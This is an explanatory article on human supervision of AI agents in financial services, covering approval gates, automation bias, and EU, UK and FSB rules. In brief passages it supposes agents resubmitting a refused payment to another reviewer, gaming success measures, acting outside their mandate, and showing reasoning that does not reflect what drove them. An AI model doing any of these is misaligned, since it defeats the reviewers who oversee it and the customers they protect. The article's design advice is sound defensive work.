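# Human-in-the-loop supervision of AI in regulated financial services, including Islamic fintech

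## What human supervision of financial AI means

Human supervision of AI in financial services means people approving, monitoring, stopping or reversing what AI systems do. Banks, insurers, brokers and financial technology (fintech) firms use AI to score borrowers, screen payments, give advice and, increasingly, carry out transactions. The usual safeguard is a person who must approve the system's decisions or who can stop them. Islamic fintech provides digital financial services that follow Islamic law. The scholars of a Shariah supervisory board also supervise these services, ruling on whether products and conduct comply with that law.

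Suppose a bank owes a software supplier $48,000. An AI agent reads the emailed invoice, finds the matching purchase order, looks up the supplier's account number, fills in a payment instruction and adds a two-line note on why the payment is due. The bank doesn't send the money until an employee in the payments team reviews the instruction and releases it.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions using tools, here a mailbox, a purchasing system and a payments system. The stop before the payment is released is an approval gate, which the agent cannot pass until a person approves. The employee who gives that approval is the reviewer. The gate has to be built into the agent's permissions. If the agent holds credentials that could release the payment and only has instructions to wait, the gate works only if the agent follows them.

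Agents like this one were in commercial use by late 2026. Coupa, which sells purchasing software, said its payment agent prepared 14 batches totaling 2,395 payments and $20.1 million in its first five weeks, though a person or a separate system still has to approve the release (PYMNTS, *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*). In a live pilot by Visa and the payments companies BILL and Billtrust, agents also complete the payment on the supplier's website after the buyer approves the invoice (The Paypers, *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*). Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects agents in the near term to work mostly as supervised co-pilots in decision processes that people still run.

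### The forms of supervision

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft from the body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists six common forms of human supervision. They differ mainly in when the person acts and what the person acts on.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect, as in the supplier payment example. The Board's own example is the approval of a health insurance claim, and it suggests this form of supervision where accuracy matters more than speed. The phrase is used more broadly outside finance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the operator guards against unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises the consequential act,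 and to machine learning, where people's responses become training data. So a firm that advertises a human in the loop could mean someone who labels examples for the next version of its model. For a payment or a loan, the relevant meaning is that a person authorises the decision.

With a human-on-the-loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of a chatbot that handles routine customer inquiries and alerts staff when its sentiment analysis detects frustration or when requests exceed what it can handle. The software's alerts largely determine when staff look, so a customer who describes a serious problem calmly may never reach a person. The Board also lists "AI-in-the-loop", in which a second AI monitors the first and people respond to its alerts. It thinks firms may need this as they deploy more AI systems.

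A human-in-command decides how much autonomy the system gets, sets its limits and manages its overall effect, without reviewing individual decisions. Examples include directors who prohibit fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business and a manager who caps the payments an agent may prepare at $10,000. The Board has this form of supervision in mind for highly autonomous systems such as agents.

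A kill switch lets a person halt or constrain the system. It can shut the system down completely, as a firm might do with a trading algorithm, or return work to people in stages. It does not reverse completed actions, such as payments an agent has already sent.

Contestability is the customer's right to appeal a decision after it is made. In the Board's example, an applicant suspects that an AI-assisted loan refusal was biased and asks a person to review it. This is the only item on the list in which someone outside the firm starts the review.

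One system can fall under several of these forms at once, depending on which decision is being classified. In one of the Financial Stability Board's case studies, a large bank runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it goes live, and the Board calls this human-in-the-loop oversight. That label fits the rules, but analysts cannot check every payment a rule affects, because the bank processes millions of payments a day. If a rule wrongly flags someone's card at a petrol station, no person has approved that decision. The arrangement may well be a good one, since the agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year.

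### When the maker is software

Finance had human checks long before it had AI. Under the maker-checker rule, the person who prepares a transaction may not release it. Large loans go to a credit committee, where the banker who wants the deal must persuade colleagues who did not negotiate it. New products and advertisements need sign-off from compliance staff, whose job is to apply the rules rather than to sell. Each check relies on a second person who is independent of the first, so a fraudster needs an accomplice and an honest mistake has to get past someone who did not make it.

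In *Governing agentic intelligence in regulated financial environments*, Khuperkar, who runs an AI company, proposes applying maker-checker largely unchanged to agents, with the agent as maker and a named person as checker. Khuperkar points out that Indian banks have worked on this principle for decades and that auditors already trust it. The analogy works well for a single payment, but it weakens as the number of payments grows and as the agent takes over more of the work before each payment.

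The clearest difference is speed and volume. An insurer in another of the Financial Stability Board's case studies receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary underwriting assessment. Each used to take one to three working days. AI now drafts the assessments for underwriters to review, and the Board gives the turnaround as about 45 seconds. If that includes the review, the underwriters can only glance at each draft. If it doesn't, review is now the slowest step, and at ten minutes a draft it would take about 670 hours a month, roughly the working time of four people. Sooner or later, someone will question whether each review needs ten minutes. Batching raises the same problem, because a checker who releases a whole batch at once takes responsibility for every payment in it with one click. Coupa's batches averaged 171 payments and $1.4 million.

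A checker can often tell where to look from a human maker's half-finished form or hesitant answer on the phone, but an AI agent can write as tidy a note for a wrong payment as for a right one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They also warn that the reasoning an agent displays may not reflect what drove its action. In that case, even a close study of the explanation would not show a reviewer why the agent acted.

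Long chains of steps are even harder to supervise. The Financial Stability Board notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and can make an error in any of them. With the $48,000 payment, a fraudster posing as the supplier might email to announce a new bank account, and the agent might update the supplier's record. The account number on the payment would then match the one on file, because the agent wrote both, and a reviewer who carefully compared them would find nothing wrong.

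In many finance departments, different employees handle the supplier record, the invoice and the payment. An agent with access to email, purchasing and payment systems can combine those separate controls under one identity, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026). The person who approves the agent's work then has to do the checks that all those colleagues used to do earlier. Keeping the approver separate from the agent formally satisfies the maker-checker rule, but it does not restore those earlier checks.

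The maker can also change without notice. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the Financial Stability Board says that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A checker who has worked beside a human colleague for a year knows where that colleague tends to slip, but similar knowledge of an agent can go out of date overnight. In its June draft, the Board suggested that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final guidance, published in October, drops that idea and tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans". The guidance also asks for risk-based triggers for human approval.

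### What the reviewer is for

A reviewer may serve four purposes, and it is easy to set up a review without deciding which of them it should serve.

The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors, such as a payment instruction for $84,000 when the invoice is for $48,000. A reviewer can also apply judgement the system lacks. A payment may be correct on paper, but the reviewer may know that the supplier's software has been failing for a week and that the bank's lawyers want to withhold the money, which nobody has entered in any system the AI agent can read. Review may also assign responsibility, so that a named person with real authority must answer for the payment if it goes wrong. Finally, a reviewer can give the customer someone to appeal to. The Financial Stability Board describes oversight as a way to improve decisions, prevent harm or provide redress, and discusses responsibility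 mostly under governance.

A review can serve one of these purposes and fail another. An employee who releases every payment unread gives the bank a named person to hold responsible but no protection against mistakes. A loan officer who checks each refusal against the applicant's file may catch a misread payslip, but has no room for judgement if bank policy forbids any departure from the score. An appeals desk gives redress to people who complain, but it is a poor way to find errors because some customers with good grounds will not complain and hardly anyone appeals against a loan they should not have received.

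Executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board argued in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want institutions to allocate responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before the technology arrived. Fairness also supports this approach, because the employee who approves an AI agent's payments chose neither the agent nor the number of payments it prepares in an hour, and may be unable to see how it got its answer. Mitchell and colleagues complain that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, while the mechanisms they would need to do it well are virtually absent. Requiring a signature from an employee in that position gives the institution someone to blame, but does not assign responsibility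 to the people who could have prevented the error.

### Automation bias and the rubber stamp

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Relying on a system that is nearly always right can be sensible. The bias shows when the system is wrong and the reviewer accepts its output despite having the means to find the error. Mitchell and colleagues pair it with anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. At an approval gate, the reviewer usually sees the system's decision first, because the instruction arrives with the amount, account and reason already filled in.

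A rubber stamp is a review that approves nearly everything regardless of whether it is right. Automation bias can cause this, but a reviewer with forty seconds per case, or with no real authority to refuse, may also pass payments while privately doubting some of them. Repetition alone can be enough. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Training reviewers to be more sceptical will do little if the problem is their caseload.

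A high approval rate alone does not show whether reviewers are checking an agent's work or rubber-stamping it. The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. This is a reasonable place to start, but a very good agent would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent prepares 2,400 payments and 12 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 2,388 of them, or 99.5%, while a rubber-stamping reviewer would approve all 2,400. Telling the two apart requires knowing which 12 payments were wrong, and a log of approvals does not include that.

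## What laws and supervisors require of the reviewer

Firms often have a legal reason to put a person between an AI system and their customers. Lawmakers and supervisors mostly agree that this person must do more than sign off on the system's decisions. They want a reviewer who understands the system and can overrule it, but they ask for much less evidence of results. None of the texts below sets a minimum detection rate, meaning the share of the system's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and a firm could comply with most of them without knowing whether its reviewers catch any errors.

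| Text | Legal force | Whom it addresses | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but the duties for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027 | Developers of high-risk AI systems and the firms that use them | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Law since 2018 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people by automated means | Hear the person affected and change the decision |
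| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Law, through national legislation due to apply from 20 November 2026 | Consumer lenders | Explain the credit assessment and review the decision |
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | Guidance | Financial institutions of all types | Intervene, with enough ability, authority and incentive to do so |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority's good-practice paper | Guidance on how to meet existing rules | UK regulated firms | Oversee the system in substance and escalate problems |

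### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes judging individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. The list excludes fraud detection and loans to companies, and it would also exclude the agent that prepared the $48,000 supplier payment. The Act's detailed oversight requirements therefore cover a €2,000 consumer loan but not an employee's release of a million-euro batch of supplier payments.

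Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

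Suppose a lender buys a scoring system that gives a self-employed applicant 41 points when the cut-off is 50. If the system handles irregular income badly, the provider should have told the lender. The loan officer's screen should show enough for the officer to suspect that irregular income explains the low score, and the software should let the officer approve the loan anyway. A screen that showed only the score, the word "refuse" and a confirm button would be hard to defend.

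Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The lender must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use and keep its logs. The fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

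Neither article requires a person to approve each loan, so a lender could choose a human-on-the-loop arrangement. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, the Act does require two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The lack of a similar rule for credit therefore appears deliberate.

The Act also does fairly little to counter automation bias. A loan officer can be fully aware of the bias and still have only ninety seconds for each file. The lender's duty to give "necessary support" might include adequate time, but the Act doesn't specify how much. It doesn't mention incentives either, so a lender could train its officers well and then pay them by the number of files they close.

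These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force from 27 July, moved the date for credit assessment to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to write standards on how providers can comply. A provider that follows an officially published standard will be presumed to meet the corresponding duty. Those standards will therefore define much of what "effective" oversight means in practice.

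A softer duty already applies. Data Protection Report notes that providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate these systems. In December 2026, the Act therefore requires a European lender to help its loan officers understand AI but not yet to give them authority to overrule it. Some systems may escape the high-risk duties for longer, because under a transitional clause in the Act as passed in 2024, those duties reach most systems already in service only when their design changes significantly. A lender that wants to avoid Article 26 thus has some reason to install its new scoring system before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

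### When a signature does not count

The GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, already applies to credit decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if the applicant explicitly consents or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the applicant can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

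A lender might try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" after the machine has decided. Europe's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines finalized in 2018. They wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a score without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines show how the authorities that can fine a lender interpret the law, though they are not law themselves.

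The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score and asked it to delete data they believed was wrong. SCHUFA explained broadly how its scoring worked but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

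The Court held that the score is itself the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case reported that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to the agency, so the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant. The lender would have to explain it but could not, because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated it.

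Under the judgment, a credit score can itself be the automated decision, even if a person nominally signs off on the result. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a lender's cut-off, and loan officers overturn four of the refusals and sign the other 996. A court could easily find that the lender draws strongly on the score, which would mean the agency made the automated decision before any officer opened a file. That finding would be much harder to reach if the officers had read payslips and bank statements and approved 150 of the 1,000. The Court gave no percentage, so lenders between those two cases have to guess whether they draw strongly on the score.

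This test measures the score's influence but not its accuracy, so competent officers, who would agree with an excellent score nearly every time, could be mistaken for rubber stamps. A lender could keep evidence of how its officers reach their decisions, such as the documents they opened and the questions they asked applicants. Alternatively, it could stop claiming that people make the decision, rely on one of the exceptions, and offer a proper human review to applicants who ask for one. That seems more honest when the officers add little, though it doesn't help applicants who never ask.

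Whoever handles those requests needs to be able to explain the score. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. An appeals officer who can see only the final score cannot give such an explanation or judge whether the score was wrong.

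The revised Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a clear explanation, express their view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The right applies even if the decision is not solely automated, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off. Through most of 2027, this right will matter more to a refused borrower than the AI Act's oversight duties, which will not yet apply.

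Britain, by contrast, has relaxed its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows firms to make most significant decisions automatically if they offer safeguards, including human intervention on request. These provisions took effect in February 2026. Decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". UK lenders therefore have less reason to fake human involvement, since they can usually automate the decision legally.

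### Ability, authority and incentive

In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board describes oversight as meaningful if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It contrasts this with oversight that is nominal or driven by box-ticking.

The payments employee who reviews the agent's $48,000 instruction could fail any part of this test. She lacks the ability if she cannot open the invoice or does not know that the agent can edit supplier records. She lacks the authority if every refusal needs a manager's consent. Even with both, she has a personal reason not to stop a payment if her annual review counts payments released per hour.

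The AI Act leaves out only the incentive condition. The Financial Stability Board suggests meeting it with performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. It also suggests that firms track when people override the system, look for patterns in those overrides and assess whether the overseers are effective. This last suggestion comes closest to requiring results, though the Board does not say how a firm should assess this or what score would be good enough.

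Some of the advice concerns matters that the reviewer cannot control. The Board recommends that staff who did not help design a live system monitor it, since its designers may be slow to see its faults. Before signing a contract, a firm buying AI from a vendor should check whether the system was built for effective human oversight and how much oversight the vendor provides when it updates the model. Otherwise, the firm's reviewers may be able to monitor the system on a dashboard but not override it.

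The Board published its final text on 15 October 2026. CNA reported that it had strengthened the recommendations on agents after feedback on the draft and because financial institutions were increasingly interested in the technology. The Board now calls more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

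The June draft already tied oversight to the same factors, so less of this is new than the headlines suggested. The draft also listed steps a firm might take, including approval checkpoints for high-risk actions and specific controls on agents that move money. The October text puts more weight on the triggers, which matters because a firm has to define them before the agent starts work. For example, an insurer might let an agent ask a customer for a missing receipt without permission, but require a person's approval before it refuses the claim. Without a trigger, the agent or an overworked supervisor ends up deciding which cases deserve attention.

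The "synthetic employees" comparison, which the Board dropped in October, was useful because it would have encouraged firms to give each agent an identity, a limited role and a named supervisor. But staff controls also assume that people understand unstated limits, and this may not hold for software. A new employee told to clear the complaints backlog by Friday will understand that she shouldn't just close every complaint unread. The final text warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". A supervisor who thinks of the agent as a junior colleague is likely to leave such limits out of its instructions.

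The Board's decisions are not binding. It describes its practices as a menu, and its June draft "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the final version as a practical toolkit that firms can tailor to their own risks. A bank cannot be fined for ignoring it, but national supervisors may well use its questions.

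### What national supervisors add

On 19 October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. The paper adds no rules. Its force comes from existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime, under which the FCA can take action against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

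National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises good practice as including trained oversight staff, clear routes for escalating problems and human oversight that is more than box-ticking. The FCA's paper also covers AI tools that staff use only to support their own decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). So a tool is still of interest to the FCA even if an employee always makes the final decision. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) also concludes from the paper that a firm cannot pass responsibility to an algorithm or a technology vendor.

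The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who would govern it. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for escalating them or challenging decisions. Without one, even a very good reviewer can be ineffective. A loan officer who notices that the model treats maternity leave as unemployment can correct the file on her desk, but the same mistake will continue in every other file until she finds someone with the power to fix the model.

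The FCA also expects firms to report more. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) says that existing rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If an employee stops an agent from sending a large payment to a fraudster, that is arguably a near-miss. Reports of such cases would start to show which errors reviewers catch, but not which they miss, and calculating a detection rate requires both.

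The FCA plans to develop a framework for AI agents with industry, other regulators and AI laboratories. It will cover an agent's identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA is not seeking new powers for now. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that the priority was to make full use of those it has.

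American bank supervisors adopted a similar test fifteen years before the Financial Stability Board. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get the model changed. They wrote that this depended on incentives, competence and influence, which closely matches the Board's list. The challenger in that guidance examines the model, including its assumptions and data, and does not approve individual loans.

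The US banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026 with a text aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI from it because the technology was changing quickly. A conventional credit model at a large US bank therefore has dedicated supervisory guidance, but an agent that reads the model's output and writes to the customer does not. The bank's general risk-management duties still apply to both.

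In November 2025 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions that cover generative AI and agents as well as other AI. Institutions would apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to risk. In January 2026 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a separate, voluntary framework for agents in any industry. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also advises organisations to audit whether their human oversight continues to work, because people come to trust a system that has behaved well.

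### Checking outputs or answering for the process

Supervisors disagree about how much a reviewer can achieve. Officials at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules and guidelines for EU banks, want human checks at several points in an AI process. The EBA's lending guidelines, which banks must make every effort to follow, already take a similar approach. Banks that use automated models for credit decisions should have procedures for overriding the model and escalating cases within their ordinary credit process. The Bank of England and Financial Stability Board executives who called reviewing individual outputs inadequate would rather hold institutions accountable for the integrity of the whole process.

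With several checks, an earlier one can catch a problem that is no longer visible at a later one. The reviewer who releases the payment has no sign that the supplier's account number was fraudulently changed, but an employee who had to approve the change could have phoned the supplier on its old phone number. However, three checks on each of 2,400 payments make 7,200 approvals, and the bank may only have added more prompts for tired people to click through.

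Some errors are invisible at all of those points. Suppose a lender using a score refuses 30% of applicants from one district and 20% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. A loan officer who sees ten files from each would expect three refusals and two, and all five might look reasonable. Someone with the whole year's decisions could spot the difference in an afternoon. The Bank of England's side has the better argument here, because an institution that relies on its loan officers to find this error will probably never find it.

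However, a bank with impeccable governance can still misread an applicant's payslip and wrongly refuse credit. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive entitle that applicant to have a person review the case, regardless of whether supervisors consider individual review a good way to manage risk. In EU consumer lending, accountability for the process can therefore supplement individual review but cannot replace it. Supervisors have more freedom to choose in areas such as document drafting or internal fraud rules, where no customer has a comparable right and the number of outputs can be enormous.

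The Financial Stability Board's October guidance leaves room for both views. It starts with the board of directors and the allocation of responsibility, then calls for human approval of an agent's actions in defined cases. This division of labour is sensible if those cases are few. A firm that defines them too broadly will be back to checking outputs one by one.

Firms make much of that choice themselves, because the Board asks them to apply its practices in proportion to their size and risk. The June draft allowed smaller firms, and any firm using AI in a less risky way, to apply only the relevant practices. Besides cost, a good argument for proportionality is that reviewers have limited attention. If a bank requires human approval of every AI output, the same people will approve meeting summaries and loan refusals, and reviewing the summaries will leave them less attention for the refusals.

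Firms rate the risk of their own AI systems, and a low rating saves them money. Human review can lower the rating. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) suggests that a firm whose AI has limited autonomy and more extensive human involvement may be able to treat the use as relatively low risk, making parts of the FCA's guidance less relevant. This is reasonable if the people involved catch mistakes, but otherwise the firm avoids controls that might have revealed that its review was ineffective. A firm can prevent this by first rating the system as though nobody reviewed its output, then lowering the rating only as far as it has evidence that its reviewers correct the system's errors.

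## How an approval gate for a financial agent is designed

To build an approval gate, a firm has to decide which of the agent's actions need approval, what the reviewer sees and can do, and what happens if nobody answers. It has to settle most of this before the agent handles its first case.

### How much authority the agent has

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels of authority.

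| Work | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Retrieve credit data | Recommend loan terms | Issue approved terms | Approve, refuse or price the loan |
| Anti-money-laundering | Retrieve evidence | Recommend what to do about an alert | Close or escalate the alert once a person agrees | Monitor accounts and act |
| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Execute trades and adapt |

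An approval gate is used at the "act with approval" level. When an agent only recommends, an employee carries out the recommendation herself. If she has to type a supplier's account number into the payment system, she may notice that it has changed since last month. With an approval gate she only has to click, so giving the agent more authority can remove this unplanned check.

The same model can work at any of these levels. As Han points out, a credit agent that summarises an applicant's file leaves the decision to a person. A bank that lets the agent refuse the loan must later be able to explain and defend what the agent did.

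A firm can also set the level separately for each action. Escalating a money-laundering alert brings in more people, while closing it usually ends the scrutiny, so a bank might let its agent escalate alerts alone but require approval to close one. A payments agent could match invoices by itself, pay them with approval and only recommend changes to supplier records. That last limit would have stopped the agent from replacing the supplier's bank details in response to a fraudster's email.

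Han argues that a firm should renew an agent's authorisation after any material change to its model, to the way its agents work together or to the evidence the firm keeps. Changing which agent acts first, or what information it receives, can change a decision even if the model stays the same. But according to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), agents in production often need adjusting every couple of days. No committee could reapprove an agent that often, so whether the rule is practical depends on what the firm counts as material. The firm should probably count a new tool or payment instruction, but not a reworded greeting.

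### What triggers a human decision

The simplest trigger for human approval is an amount. CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* describes a survey of 46,000 retail banking customers, in which 72% of those who use AI would let a bank's agent carry out one financial task. They would cap what it could approve alone at $500. A company paying suppliers would set a much higher limit, but someone can get around any limit on single payments by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. Under a $50,000 limit, for example, they could send $120,000 as three payments of $40,000. The rule should therefore also add up what each payee receives over a day or a week.

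A small payment to a stranger can be riskier than a large one to a familiar supplier. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, lists a large transfer to a new counterparty among the cases that may need human judgement. A familiar supplier should also count as new if its account number has just changed.

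The agent should also stop for human approval before taking an irreversible action. A bank can correct an invoice filed under the wrong department a week later, but it may never recover an instant payment sent to a fraudster.

Some harm to customers has little to do with the amount of money involved. Closing an account that holds $90 could leave its owner unable to buy food. The Paypers reports that the FCA praised a firm for keeping a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot uses to flag customers who may need a human adviser.

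Low confidence is a less reliable trigger for human review. The Financial Stability Board mentions systems that attach a confidence score to each output. A low score is a good reason to ask a person, but an agent may give a very high score to a fraudulent invoice if every detail matches the record it has just updated. A disagreement between two records that the agent cannot edit would be a better warning.

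Finally, a person should decide whether the agent may take a step outside its mandate. The Financial Stability Board warned in October, in a text quoted by PYMNTS, that highly autonomous agents may act "unpredictably or outside intended boundaries". An agent that misunderstands its mandate cannot reliably detect when it has exceeded that mandate, so the firm can instead list the permitted actions and have separate software stop all others.

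Pan thinks a bank should be able to explain what risk each checkpoint controls. This would help the bank decide which triggers to remove as well as which to add, since it may add one after every incident and never take any away. A bank might also want to change its thresholds quickly, such as lowering them within the hour during a wave of invoice fraud. Pan writes in The Business Times that a senior banker, asked if a bank could adjust an agent's limits immediately in response to events, said the question was hard and needed more study.

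### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer needs the source records, the proposed action, the reasons for it and the alternatives. For a supplier payment, the records are the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's account details, including when those details were last changed and by whom.

The approval screen should show each figure the agent extracts beside the page it came from, because an approver who sees only a summary can't tell which figures are wrong. In a Financial Stability Board case study, a medium-sized bank built an "AI Approver Assistant" that extracts figures from the documents of small and medium-sized businesses and drafts credit proposals. It cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. Its data extraction was over 80% accurate, which could still leave almost one figure in five wrong.

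The screen should also show why the case needs human review. A specific reason such as "account number changed two days ago" is more useful than "manual review required" because it shows the reviewer where to look. For the largest payments, the bank could show the invoice first and have the reviewer enter the amount before the agent's proposal appears. This takes longer but makes the reviewer read the invoice.

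The gate should offer alternatives because approval is the easy answer when the only other choice is rejection. If the supplier's software has been failing, the reviewer might want to pay only the undisputed half of the bill, or hold the payment until the lawyers reply. A loan officer might prefer offering a smaller loan to refusing one. The agent can draft these options, but the reviewer should be able to add others.

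### What the reviewer can do

A reviewer should be able to approve, change, refuse, escalate or halt. Approval should cover only the payee, account and amount on the screen. If the agent alters any of them afterwards, the payment should return to the queue.

A reviewer who changes a payment, for example by correcting the account number, has prepared part of the transaction. If she also releases it, she is approving her own work, which conflicts with the maker-checker rule. A second person should check at least any changes to the payee, account or amount.

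A refusal should still apply if the agent resubmits the payment. An agent with the goal of clearing all unpaid invoices might try again an hour later, perhaps with a different reviewer, so the system should link any new attempt to the earlier refusal. Refusing should also take about as little effort as approving. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a form with five fields, a tired reviewer may approve a payment to avoid the form.

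Escalated cases need to go to a named person who has time to answer. A reviewer should also be able to halt payments beyond the case under review. If three suppliers change their bank details in one morning, for example, the reviewer should be able to hold every payment to a recently changed account. The bank could then keep paying salaries while it investigates the suppliers.

### Timeouts and records

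If nobody answers before the deadline, the system should default to the outcome that people can more easily undo. It should keep holding a supplier payment, because a late fee is usually cheaper than a lost payment, and let a trading order expire, since the price may have moved. If the agent suspects that a thief is using a customer's card, waiting for approval would let the thief keep spending, so the agent could block the card at once and then ask a person whether to keep the block.

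The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests that firms record the agent's reasoning at each decision it makes alone, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including how the agent defined success. For example, a payments agent might count an invoice as settled once its status reads "closed", even if the supplier never received the money. The Board also wants firms to watch for agents that open more customer records than their task requires.

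An approval gate also needs to record the reviewer's work. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes a framework for supervising agents that write software in regulated industries. The framework would log who reviewed the work, when, what they decided and why, and what they changed.

Even a long log may not let an auditor reconstruct a decision. In an experiment by Han on credit data, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal, and the new model's explanation did not account for it. Han calls this shortfall the "Verifiability Gap", defined as the verification a decision requires minus the verification the retained evidence allows, or zero if the evidence is sufficient. Giving an agent more authority raises the verification required, so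 a log that is adequate for an agent that recommends may be inadequate for one that acts.

To close the gap, a lender would have to keep the applicant's data, the exact version of its policy and the responses it received from outside systems. Fixing the version of a model that another company hosts does not preserve everything else the decision depended on. The lender would also have to store the screen as the human reviewer saw it, because otherwise nobody could later tell whether a careful reviewer could have spotted the error.

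### Controls on agents that move money

The FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale, according to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board suggested specific controls for agents that execute transactions, especially with customers' funds.

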